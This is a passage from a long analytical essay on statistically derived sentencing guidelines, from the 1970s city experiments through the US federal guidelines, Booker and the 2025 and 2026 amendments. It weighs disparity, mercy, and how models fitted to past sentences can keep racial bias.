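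Denver's judges began using guidelines in November 1976. The courts in Chicago and Newark took part in the same federally funded project. Philadelphia's court developed its own version and introduced it in March 1979.

### The case for codifying past practice

Anthony Critelli, an Iowa judge who chaired the project's committee, thought disparity arose mainly because judges did not know what their colleagues were doing. They sentenced differently, he wrote, "not out of malice, but out of sheer ignorance." In about a tenth of his own cases, he could not readily decide on a sentence, and the choice sometimes felt like the toss of a coin. A chart would show him what his colleagues usually did. Another judge on the committee planned to choose each sentence before looking at the chart. If the two differed, he would ask himself whether he had a good reason or had let an unconscious bias affect him.

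Wilkins and colleagues also argued that description should come before reform. They said their guidelines did not show what sentences ought to be. But people could not usefully argue about whether an earlier conviction added too much to a sentence until they knew how much it added. Once the weights were written down, the public could debate them and the judges could revise them.

Other reforms of the time would have given legislatures more control over sentences. Wilkins and colleagues objected that legislators would have to fix a sentence years before the crime, with little knowledge of how judges handled similar cases, and would seldom revise it. They also expected judges to resist rules imposed by others, whereas judges who had helped write their own guidelines seemed more likely to follow them. Finally, they warned that strict rules would move discretion to police and prosecutors, who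 decide the charges.

Critelli's argument is strong when a judge shares her colleagues' aims but is unsure how to apply them. She is like Dworkin's sergeant who must pick his most experienced men, and the views of twenty colleagues should help her. The argument is weaker when judges disagree about what punishment is for, because a judge who moves towards the average may never find out whose aims she is compromising with.

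The claim that a chart merely describes practice is also hard to defend once judges are using it. A judge who must explain every departure has a reason to stay within the range, whatever the researchers say about the chart's authority.

### What the evaluators found in the data

William Rich, Paul Sutton, Todd Clear and Michael Saks evaluated the four cities' guidelines for the National Center for State Courts, an American research body. They concluded in *Sentencing by Mathematics* that the method was fundamentally flawed and had no measurable effect on sentences. They explained their reasons in an article in the center's *State Court Journal* (1982).

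Some of the flaws came from poor execution. The Denver equations were based on only 120 cases, fewer than 50 of which had complete data on all 14 predictors. With so few cases, a regression fits chance patterns. Fourteen predictors unrelated to sentencing would still appear to explain, on average, about 29% of the variance in 50 cases (14 divided by 49) and about 12% in 120 cases. The 53% reported for Denver is therefore less impressive than it looks. Most of the guideline models explained less than a third of the variance, though the evaluators added that their own models seldom did much better.

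The researchers had also pooled the decisions of different judges without checking whether the judges followed the same policy, a problem that a larger sample would not have fixed. When the evaluators checked, they found that judges gave different weights to several facts when deciding whether to imprison someone. They wrote that pooling such decisions yields only a "possibly meaningless average" of several policies.

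In their example, which resembles that of the carer, suppose a few judges give much shorter terms to offenders who seem likely to reform, while the rest think this should not affect the sentence. The average then shows slightly shorter terms for promising offenders. Both groups would reject the policy that the researchers attributed to them collectively, the first because the reduction is too small to help anyone reform, and the second because they think there should be no reduction. Companies that pool the ratings of people who disagree about chatbot answers also risk attributing to them a policy that none of them would accept.

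The evaluators also objected to how the researchers chose facts for the charts. Stepwise regression selects the facts that best predict sentences, which may not be the ones judges rely on or ought to rely on. For example, if unemployed defendants also tend to have long records, the regression may select unemployment even though the judges were thinking about the records. The evaluators doubted that any analysis of court files could separate the effects of such facts, because some combinations of them rarely occur. They suggested asking judges to sentence invented offenders instead, as Clancy and colleagues had done.

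Judges also seemed to use different grounds to decide whether to imprison someone and how long the term should be. The evaluators found that criminal record, employment and release on bail helped to predict who went to prison, while injury to a victim and the results of plea bargaining helped to predict the length of the term. The guidelines used the same facts and weights for both decisions, so the charts were simpler but did not represent how the judges sentenced.

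The most serious loss for equity and mercy was that the researchers left out facts that rarely occur. Suppose 2 defendants in 120 are terminally ill and the judge halves their sentences. Including illness barely improves the average accuracy of the predictions, so a procedure that selects facts for accuracy is likely to drop it. The researchers also missed other important facts because nobody had entered them in the files.

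The designers expected judges to depart from the guidelines in unusual cases and write down why. Denver's judges gave written reasons for only 12% of their departures. Philadelphia's judges gave them for 64%, and most of these reasons seemed legitimate, although about a tenth were too vague to use and another tenth repeated facts that the guidelines already counted. Philadelphia's record suggests that judges can explain their exceptions if they take the duty seriously. In Denver, a researcher reading the files usually could not have told whether a judge had departed from the guidelines out of mercy or on a whim.

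The judges had the power to change the guidelines, but they told interviewers that they did not feel competent to assess the statistics. The researchers therefore made many small decisions about coding and the choice of variables, even though these decisions affected how long people would spend in prison.

### What happened to sentences

The designers had made the recommended ranges wide enough to include 80 to 90% of the sentences in their original samples. If the charts had described the judges accurately, a similar share of later sentences should have fallen inside the ranges even if every judge had ignored the guidelines, but the actual shares were much lower.

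| Share of sentences that matched the guidelines | Denver | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to imprison | about 70% | about 74% |
| Minimum term | 42% | 37% |
| Maximum term | 55% | 49% |
| All of these together | 47% | 51.3% |

Even the 70% in the first row is a weak result. Denver's judges imprisoned about 60% of convicted defendants, so a chart that recommended prison for everyone would have matched them about 60% of the time.

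To test whether judges' resistance to the guidelines explained the low figures, the evaluators applied the Denver chart to cases from before its introduction. It matched the judges' choices between prison and release about as often in those cases as in later ones. The judges had apparently carried on as before, and the chart had never described their decisions well.

Disparity did not fall either. The evaluators defined it as differences in sentences that were due to race or sex, or that they could not explain by anything about the offence or the offender. In both Denver and Philadelphia, the facts on the charts predicted sentences no better after the guidelines were introduced than before, whereas they would have predicted them better if the guidelines had worked. Where sentences had differed by race or sex, the differences stayed about the same size.

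How the courts operated helps explain this. Denver's judges did not give the guidelines to lawyers, and few lawyers looked them up. Chicago's judges filled in the worksheet after passing sentence, if at all. Philadelphia's court had come to depend on unequal sentences to keep jury trials rare. It sent nearly all jury trials to a handful of very severe judges, and defendants convicted by juries received sentences roughly ten years longer than those of similar defendants who had waived a jury. Almost 97% of convictions took place without a jury. If the guidelines had made sentences uniform, defendants would have lost their main reason for avoiding a jury, and the court could not have handled the extra trials.

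The Philadelphia data cover only the first six months, and the guidelines might have had more influence as new judges arrived. All of the guidelines were voluntary, and the evaluators thought that guidelines with legal force might work. The study found that these judges largely ignored these charts, but it did not test what would happen if judges had to follow an accurate model of their past decisions.

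### How leaving race out can keep its influence

The economist Franklin Fisher and the statistician Joseph Kadane asked what would happen if the technical work went better. Fisher and Kadane, in *Empirically Based Sentencing Guidelines and Ethical Considerations* (1983), begin with a court that has considered only proper facts. They write its sentences as

S = δ + αR + ε

Here S is the length of the sentence, R stands for the proper facts, such as the number of earlier convictions, and α is the weight the court gives them. The baseline δ is the average sentence when R is zero, and ε is the difference between a particular sentence and the average for cases with the same R. The guidelines recommend δ + αR and are meant to reduce ε.

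Fisher and Kadane argue that a researcher with enough cases can estimate the average weights precisely even when individual sentences vary widely around them. They are answering the objection that an equation that fits the data badly is a poor guide to past practice, while one that fits well leaves little disparity to reduce. Their argument weakens one of the evaluators' complaints, since a model that explains only a third of the variance may still describe the average accurately. It does not apply to the Denver equations, which were fitted to too few cases to estimate 14 weights with any precision.

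Even in this simple situation, somebody has to make an ethical choice about how far a judge may depart from the recommendation before she must give reasons. Fisher and Kadane point out that the limit can differ by direction. A court that feared cruelty more than leniency could demand reasons for any sentence six months above the recommendation, but only for those more than a year below it. They also warn against reducing ε too far, because part of it comes from relevant but unrecorded facts, and a good court would want to keep that variation.

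Now suppose the court has also been treating Black defendants more harshly. The equation becomes

S = δ + αR + βI + ε

where I is 1 for a Black defendant and 0 for a white one, and β is the extra time that the court adds because of race. (Fisher and Kadane code race the other way round, which makes no difference to the argument.) The obvious remedy is to leave race out of the equation. Gottfredson and colleagues had suggested that a parole board which balanced risk, severity and conduct in prison, and ignored race, was unlikely to face accusations of racial bias. But if I is missing and Black defendants tend to have more earlier convictions, the regression attributes part of the effect of race to those convictions.

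In an invented example of this, a court sentences each defendant to 10 months, plus 4 months for each prior conviction, plus 6 months if the defendant is Black. White defendants have 0 or 2 prior convictions and Black defendants have 2 or 4, with all four groups equally common. The sentences are therefore 10 and 18 months for the white groups, and 24 and 32 months for the Black groups.

If an analyst removes race from the data and fits a straight line to these sentences, the result is 10 + 5.5 × priors. The true weight on each prior is 4 months, and the fitted weight is 1.5 months higher because priors are correlated with race. In these data, each additional prior goes with a rise of 0.25 in the proportion of defendants who are Black. Multiplying that by the 6 months added for Black defendants gives 1.5.

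This model gives the same sentence to any two defendants with the same record, so it passes an obvious test of racial fairness. Defendants of either race with 2 priors receive 21 months. But Black defendants with 4 priors still receive 32 months, as they did from the biased court. That court's average sentence was 14 months for white defendants and 28 for Black defendants, a gap of 14 months. The model reduces the gap to 11. A rule that ignored race and kept the true weight of 4 months per prior would produce a gap of 8 months, all due to differences in priors. The model's gap is 3 months wider, so half of the 6-month direct effect of race remains even though the model was fitted without data on race.

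The guideline researchers risked making this error. According to the National Center for State Courts evaluation, they dropped race, sex and bail status from their analysis before finding out whether these had influenced the judges.

### Why somebody must choose the baseline

Fisher and Kadane's remedy is to include race in the equation when estimating the weights and then remove it. In the invented court, an analyst who does this finds the correct weights, 4 months per prior and 6 months for being Black. She can then write a rule that adds 4 months per prior for everybody, but she cannot determine from the data what base sentence those months should be added to.

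White defendants used to start from 10 months and Black defendants from 16, but the new rule needs a single starting point for both. Fisher and Kadane set it by choosing one value of the race variable I, which they call I′, for every future defendant. Setting I′ to 0 starts everyone from 10 months, as the court used to do for white defendants. Setting it to 1 starts everyone from 16, as the court did for Black defendants, and setting it to ½ starts everyone from 13.

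| | Past sentences | Model without race | Baseline 10 (I′ = 0) | Baseline 13 (I′ = ½) | Baseline 16 (I′ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, 0 priors | 10 | 10 | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| White, 2 priors | 18 | 21 | 18 | 21 | 24 |
| Black, 2 priors | 24 | 21 | 18 | 21 | 24 |
| Black, 4 priors | 32 | 32 | 26 | 29 | 32 |
| Gap between averages | 14 | 11 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Average for everyone | 21 | 21 | 18 | 21 | 24 |

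All three race-free rules have the same gap and treat defendants with equal records equally, but they differ in how much punishment they impose. Someone who thinks the extra 6 months wronged Black defendants will probably want a baseline of 10, since a higher one would extend that wrong to more people. Someone who believes white defendants were punished too lightly might defend 16. The past decisions do not determine which baseline to use, because the court had two and never chose between them.

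The baseline of 13 depends on the racial mix of the cases, though it may look neutral because it keeps the average sentence at 21 months. If only a quarter of the defendants had been Black, keeping the average would have required a baseline of 11.5. Fisher and Kadane argue that anyone who preserves the old average is judging that it was right, even though racial bias helped produce it.

Letting the computer choose the baseline and weights that best fit past sentences doesn't solve the problem either. Fisher and Kadane show that this produces the model without race again. In the example, that model's average squared error is 4.5, compared with 9 for the race-free rule with a baseline of 13. Its error is lower because it preserves half of the court's bias, so anyone who compared the two by their accuracy in reproducing past sentences would choose the biased one.

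Each additional improper influence requires another choice. Fisher and Kadane give the example of a guilty plea, which they assume should not affect the sentence. In Philadelphia, analysts knew that conviction by a jury greatly lengthened sentences, but they left this factor out of the guidelines because they doubted that it was constitutional. They then had to decide whether to sentence everyone as if they had faced a jury or as if no one had, and the resulting sentences would differ by about ten years.

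The remaining gap of 8 months may also reflect injustice. If police have watched Black neighbourhoods more closely, Black defendants may have more convictions for the same behaviour, and a rule that counts prior convictions will pass that injustice on. Fisher and Kadane consider adjusting each person's record for race as well, but they are wary of this because courts would end up relying on regression estimates instead of looking at the individual offender.

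### Minnesota's alternative

Fisher and Kadane disliked fitting guidelines to past decisions and called it "a species of computer-driven conservatism." They thought an ethical expert, asked whether to treat everyone as the court had treated white defendants or as it had treated Black defendants, might well reject both and propose a new scale of punishments. They preferred Minnesota's approach of deriving guidelines from principles.

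Minnesota's guidelines took effect on 1 May 1980. Frase's *Sentencing Reform in Minnesota, Ten Years After* describes them as a pioneering effort to reduce discretion in sentencing and parole and to make felony punishment more uniform and proportional. The National Academies panel distinguished descriptive guidelines, which judges followed voluntarily, from prescriptive ones, which set the sentence a judge should presume to be correct.

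Principles alone rarely determine a specific sentence. Proportionality requires a longer sentence for robbery than for theft, but it doesn't settle whether the robber should serve two years or four. Past practice at least supplies numbers, and the commission that wrote the federal guidelines in the 1980s also used it as a starting point. People who write prescriptive guidelines must also decide whose principles to follow. That choice will be controversial, but the public can see it and object to it. When guidelines are fitted to past decisions by regression, the same choice is built into them, and even the judges who made those decisions may not notice it.

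Past decisions can still help people who start from principles. Fisher and Kadane accept that the estimated weights may inform such people's choices. The National Center's evaluators proposed fitting a separate model to each judge and showing the results to sentencing policymakers so they could debate the differences. In the court with the carers, these models would reveal the two groups of judges behind the average, and policymakers could ask each group for its reasons.

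## The United States federal sentencing guidelines, 1987 to 2026

Federal judges had almost no guidance on sentencing until 1 November 1987, when the US Sentencing Commission's guidelines took effect. Frankel had proposed such a commission in lectures in 1971, and Congress created it in the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984. Some of the Act's supporters wanted to end undue leniency and others undue severity, but they agreed that judges needed more direction. The Act also abolished parole, so prisoners would serve close to the sentence the judge announced.

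Unlike judges in Denver and Philadelphia, who had been free to ignore their charts, federal judges had to sentence within the new guidelines unless they could give a reason that an appeals court would accept. The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, so researchers can compare sentences from before, during and after the period when they were binding.

### How the Commission estimated past practice

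The U.S. Sentencing Commission explained its method in a 1987 report to Congress. It had a computer file of nearly 100,000 recent federal convictions, but the file lacked many facts that matter at sentencing and did not show how long anyone had served in prison. The Commission therefore drew a sample of 11,000 people convicted in the year ending September 1985. Probation officers supplied extra details and full presentence reports for 10,500 of them, and the Bureau of Prisons supplied the time each had served or would probably serve.

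The analysts wanted to know the typical sentence for a first-time offender convicted at trial, because the guidelines would deal with criminal records and guilty pleas separately. Few such offenders existed, so the analysts fitted a statistical model to the sample to infer how judges would have treated them. For prison terms of more than a year, they divided the time served by 0.85 to allow for early release for good behaviour.

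The Commission expressed sentences on a scale of 43 levels. Adding six levels roughly doubled the sentence, so each level added about 12%. A first offender convicted at trial of robbing a bank of $5,000 was at about level 21, or 37 to 46 months. Carrying a weapon added three or four levels, and a guilty plea subtracted about the same number. The Act limited the gap between the top and bottom of each range to six months or 25%, whichever was greater.

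The Commission knew that its model mixed different judges' policies. A footnote in the report describes one judge who is lenient with drug users because he thinks they have diminished capacity, another who gives them long terms to prevent new crimes, and a third who ignores drug use. The estimates combined all three and did "not represent the decision criteria of any one judge." The Commission argued that judges generally agreed about the main facts, such as injuries, weapons and the amount stolen. That is a fair defence of the weights on those facts, but not of the weight on drug use.

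Averaging was also a problem where judges disagreed about whether to use prison at all. First offenders convicted at trial of embezzling $5,000 from a bank served about 4 to 10 months if they went to prison, but only 33% of them did, so the overall average was two to three months. A guideline based only on those who went to prison would have given everyone about seven months, roughly tripling the average. A guideline of two to three months for everyone would have preserved the average, but either guideline would have imprisoned the two-thirds whom judges had not sent to prison.

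### Where the guidelines left past practice

The Commission used the estimates as a starting point and changed many of them deliberately.

| Crime | Past practice | The Commission's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Robbing a person | Considerably shorter sentences than for robbing a bank, even in otherwise similar cases | Treat the two crimes almost alike, since it found no persuasive reason for the difference |
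| Fraud, embezzlement and tax evasion | Considerably shorter sentences than for equivalent thefts | Raise them to the level for theft, which it lowered slightly |
| Drug offences | Much shorter sentences than Congress wanted after passing a new drug law in 1986 | Follow the new law |
| Murder, rape and aggravated assault | Sentences that the Commission thought inadequate | Raise them substantially |

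For firearms offences, the statistics explained so little that the Commission read individual case files and consulted practitioners to work out a rationale. It also left out any fact that changed the sentence by less than 12%. An early attempt to include every relevant fact had produced extremely complicated guidelines that often gave illogical sentences. The Commission thought that important distinctions missing from past practice were probably rare, and that judges could handle them by sentencing outside the range.

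Fisher and Kadane had argued that somebody must decide which past differences in sentencing should be kept, and the Commission made several such decisions openly. *Introducing the "Heartland Departure"* (2004) nevertheless describes the sentencing grid as only an average of earlier sentences, which is wrong for drug offences and fraud but closer to the truth for crimes where the Commission accepted its estimates.

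The Commission pointed out that even a guideline centred exactly on the old average would have changed what judges did, because it would remove the very lenient and very harsh sentences, and described this as the purpose of the guidelines. But if judges had sometimes shown mercy through unusually short sentences or probation, a narrow range around the average would remove that mercy along with the arbitrary leniency.

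### Robinson's dissent

One of the seven voting commissioners, the law professor Paul Robinson, refused to support the guidelines. In *Dissenting View of Commissioner Paul H. Robinson* (1987), he argued that an average of rational sentences may be irrational. He gave the example of a young addict who sells drugs to acquaintances to pay for his own. One judge imposes a long prison term to deter other sellers. Another imposes a very short term followed by supervised treatment, because curing the addiction seems the best way to stop the dealing. The average sentence is too short to deter anyone and includes no treatment.

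Robinson had other objections to the data. The Commission had turned to averages only in the last few weeks, after the earlier numbers, which he thought were largely intuitive, proved hard to defend. A consultant, the sociologist Richard Berk, had warned that the estimates showed past sentencing only in "very broad brush strokes" and that the Commission should not take them literally. The figures for time served also left out the roughly half of federal offenders who received some punishment other than prison. The research director told Robinson that he believed the Commission had sometimes lowered the figures to allow for probation, but Robinson could not establish when or how.

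Both sides relied on the same subsection of the Act. It required the Commission to determine the average sentences for different kinds of cases. But those averages were not binding, and the Commission was to develop its own ranges independently to serve the purposes of punishment. Robinson wanted the Commission to work out the ranges from those purposes first and then compare them with past practice. A large difference would show where people were likely to object and where the Commission should recheck its reasoning.

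The Commission answered that Congress had refused to rank the purposes of punishment, and that neither main theory could supply exact numbers. People who think punishment should match what an offender deserves cannot say how many months that is, and those who want to prevent crime lack the data to say which sentence would prevent it best. The Commission also thought the theories generally led to the same result in practice. The young addict is a good counterexample, and the Commission's own footnote about drug users describes much the same disagreement.

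Robinson also thought the guidelines ignored important differences between cases. Under the 1987 rules, a burglar who beat the homeowner got the same range as one who did not. Two killers with very different degrees of blame also got the same range, 57 to 71 months. In one case, a father comes back from hunting, sees a drunk driver run over and kill his child, and immediately shoots the driver. In the other, a man repeatedly stabs someone who punched him in a bar. Robinson wanted a fuller set of binding rules and distrusted the discretion that the guidelines still left to judges. His dissent therefore supports making the rules more equitable more than it supports letting judges show mercy.

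### Typical cases and exceptions

The Commission dealt with unusual cases through departures, which are sentences outside the recommended range for stated reasons. In its original explanation, reprinted in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2005), it asked judges to treat each guideline as covering a "heartland" of typical cases. Under the Act, a judge could depart only because of a circumstance that the Commission had not adequately considered. This resembles Aristotle's account of equity. But the Commission could in principle rule out a ground for departure by announcing that it had considered that ground, and it discouraged several of the grounds on which judges are most likely to be merciful.

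According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), Congress required the guidelines to be neutral about race, sex, national origin, creed and socioeconomic status, and to reflect the "general inappropriateness" of considering education, vocational skills, employment, family ties and community ties when recommending prison. A Senate committee had feared that judges would imprison people for lacking a job or a stable home. The Commission then adopted a policy that these facts, along with age and physical and mental condition, were not ordinarily relevant to a departure. Although Congress's rule was meant to protect people without families, the policy made it harder for judges to spare defendants whose families depended on them.

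If the guideline for the carer's offence had been centred on the usual 24 months, the range would have been about 21 to 27 months. A judge who wanted to give her 6 months would have had to show that her family situation was exceptional. Some judges might have succeeded, since few defendants are the only carer for a dying parent. If none had, the lenient judges would have had to give at least 21 months. The average sentence for carers would then have risen from 16.8 months to 22.8. The gap between lenient and strict judges would have shrunk from 18 months to 3, which a researcher measuring disparity would have recorded as a large improvement.

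The limits became stricter in 2003, when Congress told the Commission to reduce departures. Under the amendment published by the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2003), a judge could combine reasons for leniency that were not enough individually only if together they made the case exceptional, each was present to a substantial degree, and the guidelines identified each one. In cases involving children and sexual offences, judges could depart downward only on grounds that the manual expressly listed.

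### Disparity while the guidelines were binding

In 1999, James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith estimated the guidelines' effect on disparity between judges, using courts that assigned cases at random. In 1986 and 1987, the average sentences of two typical judges in the same court differed by an expected 17%, or 4.9 months. In 1988 to 1993, the expected gap was 11%, or 3.9 months. The gap shrank more in percentage terms than in months because sentences had become longer. These figures imply that the average rose from about 29 months to about 35.

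Paul Hofer and Kevin Blackwell of the Commission's research staff, working with Barry Ruback, used the same approach to compare 1984–85 with 1994–95. The judge's identity accounted for a little over 2% of the variation in sentences before the guidelines and a little over 1% afterwards. Most of the rest came from differences between the cases, so even a small share could still reflect meaningful differences between judges. If judges account for 2% of the variance, the standard deviation of their effects is about 14% of the standard deviation of all sentences. Hofer and his colleagues considered the improvement modest and found signs that regional differences in drug sentences had grown.

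Like other studies based on random assignment, these two measured level noise. They could not show how much the guidelines reduced pattern noise, although narrow ranges probably did reduce it, because a judge who is unusually hard on fraud has little room to act on that view if the range for a particular fraud is 15 to 21 months. They also could not show how much variation had moved to prosecutors, whose charges and plea bargains now had more influence on the sentence. If two prosecutors charged the same conduct differently, two judges could follow the guidelines perfectly and still give different sentences.

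Stith also co-wrote the best-known attack on the guidelines, *Fear of Judging* (1998), with José Cabranes, a federal appeals judge. They argued that judges used to consider the whole person and take moral responsibility for the sentence, but under the guidelines spent the hearing adding up points. Much of what a judge learned about the defendant, they said, could not affect the result.

A defender of the guidelines can reply that individual judgment had treated defendants unequally. The judges in the Second Circuit experiment were free to consider the whole person, and they still disagreed widely about the same defendants. The guidelines also allowed departures, at least in exceptional cases. This reply is strong where judges had chosen different sentences for no particular reason, but weaker against Stith and Cabranes where a judge had noticed something important that the Commission had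 left out.

### Judges after *Booker*

The guidelines stopped being binding in January 2005, when the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Booker*. A jury had found that Freddie Booker possessed at least 50 grams of crack cocaine, which, with his criminal record, gave a range of 210 to 262 months. At sentencing, the judge found that he had possessed a further 566 grams and had obstructed justice. With those findings, the guidelines required at least 360 months, and the judge imposed that minimum. The Supreme Court ruled that such increases violated the right to trial by jury, and its remedy was to make the guidelines advisory. Justice Stephen Breyer, who had been a member of the original Commission, wrote the part of the decision that set out the remedy.

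Judges still have to calculate the range and treat it as a starting point. They then consider the broader factors Congress listed in the statute, including the defendant's history and characteristics, the purposes of punishment and the need to avoid unwarranted disparity. A sentence outside the range on these grounds is called a variance. Congress's instruction about family ties and employment applies to the Commission when it writes the guidelines, but does not stop judges from considering those facts.

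Two decisions in 2007 made this freedom more secure. In *Kimbrough*, the Supreme Court allowed judges to vary from the guidelines when they disagreed with the Commission's policy on crack cocaine. In *Gall*, it upheld a sentence of probation for a man whose guidelines range was 30 to 37 months in prison. Brian Gall had joined an ecstasy ring as a student, but he left it after a few months, finished his degree and found work in construction before federal agents questioned him. He started his own business after he was indicted. His judge would have had great difficulty giving so light a sentence when the guidelines were binding.

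Some variances turn out badly. *United States of America v. Malachi Mathias Moon Seals* (Tymkovich, 2026), an appeal ruling, describes a man convicted of threatening members of Congress, whose guideline range was 33 to 41 months. The prosecution, the probation office and the defence all asked for probation, and the judge agreed "with severe hesitation." Within days, the man had threatened a former federal official. A record of initial sentences would show probation for both him and Gall, so a model trained only on such records could not learn that Gall's sentence had worked out much better.

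Differences between judges grew after *Booker*. Ryan Scott studied ten judges in Boston, where the court assigned cases at random, and found that the judge's effect on sentence length had roughly doubled. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the three most lenient judges gave average sentences of 25.5 months or less, and the two most severe gave 51.4 months or more. Some judges went below the guidelines about as often as before, while others did so three or four times as often.

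Crystal Yang found a similar change in national data. Before *Booker*, a defendant who drew a judge one standard deviation harsher than average received 2.8 extra months in prison. After *Kimbrough* and *Gall*, the figure was 5.9 months. If judges' averages follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen judges differ by about 1.13 standard deviations, so the typical gap between them grew from 3.2 to 6.7 months. The later gap is wider than the 4.9 months that Anderson and his colleagues found before the guidelines. But the average sentence had risen to about four years, so the gap was about 14% of the average, between the 17% they found before the guidelines and the 11% they found after. The comparison is rough because the methods differ, but it suggests that advisory guidelines kept some of the earlier reduction in level noise.

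How much of the new variation is unwanted depends on why judges sentenced outside the guidelines. Scott's figures suggest that some of the gap came from disagreement about the guidelines themselves. One judge may often sentence below the guideline ranges because she thinks they are too severe, while a colleague who also thinks so follows them because he believes the Commission should set sentencing policy. Their sentencing records would differ even if they agreed about what every defendant deserved.

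### Race and the guideline range

A rule can reduce noise while making every judge apply the same bias. The 1986 drug law treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder, and the Commission built that ratio into its guidelines. Most people sentenced for crack offences were Black. Judges who consistently followed the guidelines therefore gave Black defendants longer sentences for drug crimes that many experts considered comparable. *Kimbrough* let judges reject the ratio, and in 2010 Congress reduced it to 18 to 1.

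Giving judges more discretion could also have increased bias, and researchers disagree about whether it did. In a separate study, Yang found that the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences grew by almost two months after *Booker*, about 4% of the average sentence. The gap was wider among judges appointed after the decision. Prosecutors also seemed to respond to judges' new freedom by charging Black defendants with crimes that carried longer mandatory minimums.

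Sonja Starr and Marit Rehavi (2013) found no sign that the Supreme Court's decision in *Booker* had widened racial gaps in sentencing. They criticized earlier studies for comparing defendants with the same guideline range, since the range depends partly on decisions by prosecutors. If prosecutors bring a more serious charge against a Black defendant than against a white defendant who did the same thing, a comparison within ranges misses the difference. Starr and Rehavi instead followed cases from arrest to sentence and looked for a break in the trend when the Court decided *Booker*. They did find large racial gaps that they could not explain by the arrest offence or the defendant's background.

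The studies may be less contradictory than they look. A test for a sudden break is good at detecting an immediate effect but would probably miss one that grew over several years as new judges joined the courts. Yang's comparison can detect a slow change, though it is harder to be sure that *Booker* caused it. The evidence for an immediate rise in racial disparity therefore looks weak, and a gradual rise remains possible.

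Both studies give a reason to be careful about training a model with the guideline range as a neutral measure of how serious a crime was. A model that treats defendants with the same range identically could still reproduce racial differences in charging, much as a model that isn't given race can reproduce bias through earlier convictions.

### The amendments of 2025 and 2026

Once judges could vary, they had less need to depart. *No More Math Without Subtraction*, a paper by federal defenders, reports that in the first three quarters of 2010 judges relied on departures alone in 2% of cases and on the statute's factors in 14.5%. The U.S. Sentencing Commission had just relaxed its policy so that age, military service and physical and mental condition "may be relevant" to a departure. The paper objects that judges still had to find these characteristics present to an unusual degree. The Commission's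 *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025) shows that departures kept declining as variances replaced them.

In 2025, the U.S. Sentencing Commission removed nearly all the departure provisions, together with its policy statements on personal characteristics. The change took effect on 1 November 2025 (The Federal Docket, *2025 U.S. Sentencing Guidelines Go Into Effect*, 2025). Judges now calculate the range and go straight to the statute's factors. Reductions for helping prosecutors and for certain quick guilty pleas remain in the manual. The Commission intended the change to leave sentencing outcomes the same, because a judge who would have departed can rely on the same facts for a variance.

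Judges who had already stopped using departures may sentence as before. A judge who gave weight to the Commission's advice that family ties were not ordinarily relevant may now feel freer to spare the carer, since that advice is no longer part of the guidelines. But the old provisions also gave judges a shared list of grounds for leniency and some indication of how unusual a case had to be. "History and characteristics of the defendant" covers nearly everything, so a researcher can learn little about why a judge was lenient from a record that gives only this ground. With little more than a year of sentences available, researchers cannot yet tell which effect is larger.

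In its next round of simplification, the Commission cut the list of facts that raise or lower the offence level. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) deleted 26 of 298 such "specific offense characteristics" because no court had applied them in the previous five years. Courts had rarely or never applied them in the previous 25 years. The amendment was due to take effect on 1 November 2026 unless Congress intervened. By early December, the Commission had moved the 2025 manual to its website's archive, which strongly suggests that the new version was in force.

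Most of the deletions have little to do with mercy. One removed a five-level increase for aircraft piracy that caused a death, and another an increase for brandishing a weapon while stealing cultural treasures. But one removed a reduction of three levels, or nearly 30%, for some people convicted of dealing in chemicals used to make drugs who had not known or believed that anyone would use them that way. A judge can still take such a defendant's ignorance into account through a variance, which limits the damage, but the range no longer reflects it. The guidelines of the 1970s also left out rare facts, but they did so because those facts barely improved the predictions, whereas the Commission were shortening a manual.

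The Commission had also considered a new reduction for people who made serious efforts to reform after their crimes, and published two versions of it for comment (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2025). Law360's *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda* reports that the commissioners left it out of the package they adopted in April 2026. Repentance is one of the grounds for mercy that Tasioulas defends. For now, whether a defendant's reform lowers her sentence depends on whether her judge agrees with him.

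### Whose views the sentences record

A federal sentence passed since 1987 reflects both what the judge thinks and what the guidelines recommend. While the guidelines were binding, a judge who gave 21 months may have wanted to give 6. Since *Booker* made them advisory, she can give 6, but if she gives 21, it is still hard to know why. She may agree with the Commission, defer to it, or be anchored by the first number she calculated.

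A simple model makes the difficulty clear. Let V be the sentence a judge would choose without guidelines, G the sentence the guidelines recommend, and w the weight she gives to the recommendation, between 0 and 1. Her sentence is then

S = (1 − w)V + wG

Suppose the guidelines recommend 24 months for some offence and judges give 22 on average. The judges may prefer 22 months and ignore the guidelines, or they may prefer 20 and give the guidelines half the weight. More cases of the same kind will not show which explanation is right, because the guidelines recommend 24 months in all of them.

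A change in the guidelines can help estimate w and V. Suppose the Commission raises its recommendation from 24 months to 36 and the average sentence rises from 22 to 28. A 12-month change in G has then produced a 6-month change in S, so the weight w is a half and V is 20 months. This calculation assumes that prosecutors keep bringing the same charges and that judges do not come to see the crime as more serious because of the change. Neither assumption is reliable, particularly when the Commission is responding to a new law.

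Marvin Peugh committed bank fraud when the guidelines recommended a sentence of 30 to 37 months. By the time he was sentenced, the Commission had raised the range to 70 to 87 months, and the judge gave him 70. In *Peugh v. United States* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that using the higher range was unconstitutional retroactive punishment, reasoning that the guidelines still strongly influenced sentences even though judges were free to reject them.

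In Yang's comparison, judges appointed after *Booker* seemed less attached to the guidelines than judges who had worked under them when they were binding, which suggests that the earlier judges had formed a habit of following them. A model trained on the earlier judges' sentences would learn that habit as if it were their opinion of what defendants deserved.

Even the newer judges do not give a clean measure of V. Many had spent years arguing about guideline ranges as prosecutors or defence lawyers, and few judges active in 2026 can have sentenced anyone before the guidelines existed. Their sense of what sentence a bank robbery deserves may come partly from the Commission's numbers, which were based partly on the sentences judges were imposing in 1985.

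## Models that outperform the people they copy

In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists found that a simple formula fitted to an expert's past judgments often predicts outcomes more accurately than the expert does. They called the technique judgmental bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the bootstrap resampling used in statistics. This finding is the strongest argument for imitation because researchers fit the formula only to the expert's judgments, not to the outcomes.

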